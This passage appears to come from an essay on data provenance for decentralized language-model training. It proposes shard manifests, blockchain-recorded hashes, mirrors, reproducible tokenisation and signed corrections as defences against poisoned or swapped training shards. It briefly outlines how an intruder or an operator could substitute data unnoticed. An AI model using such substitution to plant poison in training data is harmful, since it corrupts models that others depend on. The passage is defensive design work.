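The easiest change is to name the commit of every source corpus, including those used in the final phase. This adds a line or two to a model card. Readers could then distinguish the FineWeb release with the crawler-trap page from the one without it, and later researchers would know where to look if somebody found poison in a particular version.

A manifest of the finished shards would take slightly more work, because peers' software would have to check it, but the technique is routine. For example, *fineweb16k*, a small tokenised slice of FineWeb for optimizer research, has 300 million training tokens in three shards. Its manifest lists a SHA-256 hash for every file, and the software packages that use the data check the files against it.

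The same check would require very little computation in a large run. At four bytes per token, the text that a Covenant-72B peer trains on in one round comes to 47 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in a fraction of a second. The run's operator could also have recorded the manifest's own 32-byte hash on the blockchain before training began, since peers already recorded their storage locations there. An intruder in the object storage could then have replaced a shard and its manifest, but not the hash on the blockchain.

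An operator that publishes the manifest only after the run could list clean shards that nobody trained on. Peers who had kept their downloads could expose this, but many would have deleted them to make room for new ones. Publishing the manifest before the first round, with a dated addition for any later mixture, would commit the operator to the listed shards in advance.

Reproducible tokenisation would let outsiders trace the shards back to the original corpus. *data pipeline*, the documentation for a model-training challenge based on FineWeb, provides a script that rebuilds tokenised shards from a published set of documents. A checksum covers the list of documents and their order, so users can confirm they are starting from the same material. For Pluralis-8B, the operator would also have to publish the program and random seed used to mix FineWeb-Edu's 1,630 files into 10,080 shards.

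Independent mirrors would make such checks possible after the run ends. At four bytes per token, the data for the main phase of Covenant-72B takes up about 4.4 terabytes, and the text used for Pluralis-8B about two terabytes. On a 500-megabit connection, a university could copy the larger set in around 19 hours. A mirror helps most if its owner takes the copy before training and publishes the hashes separately. Peers could then download shards from either source, and an attacker would have to break into both to replace a shard unnoticed. If the operator later shut down its storage, researchers could still use the mirror to look for the cause of a strange behaviour in the model.

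Mirrors make it hard to remove a document completely, even for a good reason such as private information in the text. The operator can delete its own copy but can't force others to delete theirs. Publishing only the hashes and the recipe avoids redistributing the text, but auditors then depend on the source corpus staying online.

In a design like Pluralis-8B's, operators could add a public log of what the trainers read. Pluralis's monitoring system already recorded which shard each trainer was reading and how far it had got. Together with a manifest, the log would show which documents the operator says had reached the model by a given day. To test whether the trainers had used those documents, an auditor could choose a sequence from the log, repeat the first stage's calculation and compare the result with the activations that a contributor had received. The auditor would need the first stage's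 weights from that point in training, but Pluralis eventually wants to prevent anyone from extracting the weights from the network, so allowing this test would be a much bigger change than publishing hashes.

Operators could also make corrections visible and still act quickly. Suppose somebody finds a poisoned document in round 3,000. The operator removes it, publishes a second manifest with the reason for the change, and announces that all peers and the validator will switch to the new version in round 3,010. Peers that have already downloaded the affected shard discard it. To guard against a stolen account, the peers' software could accept a new manifest only if a second organisation has also signed it. That might delay an urgent correction by a few hours, but the operator could skip the suspect shard in the meantime.
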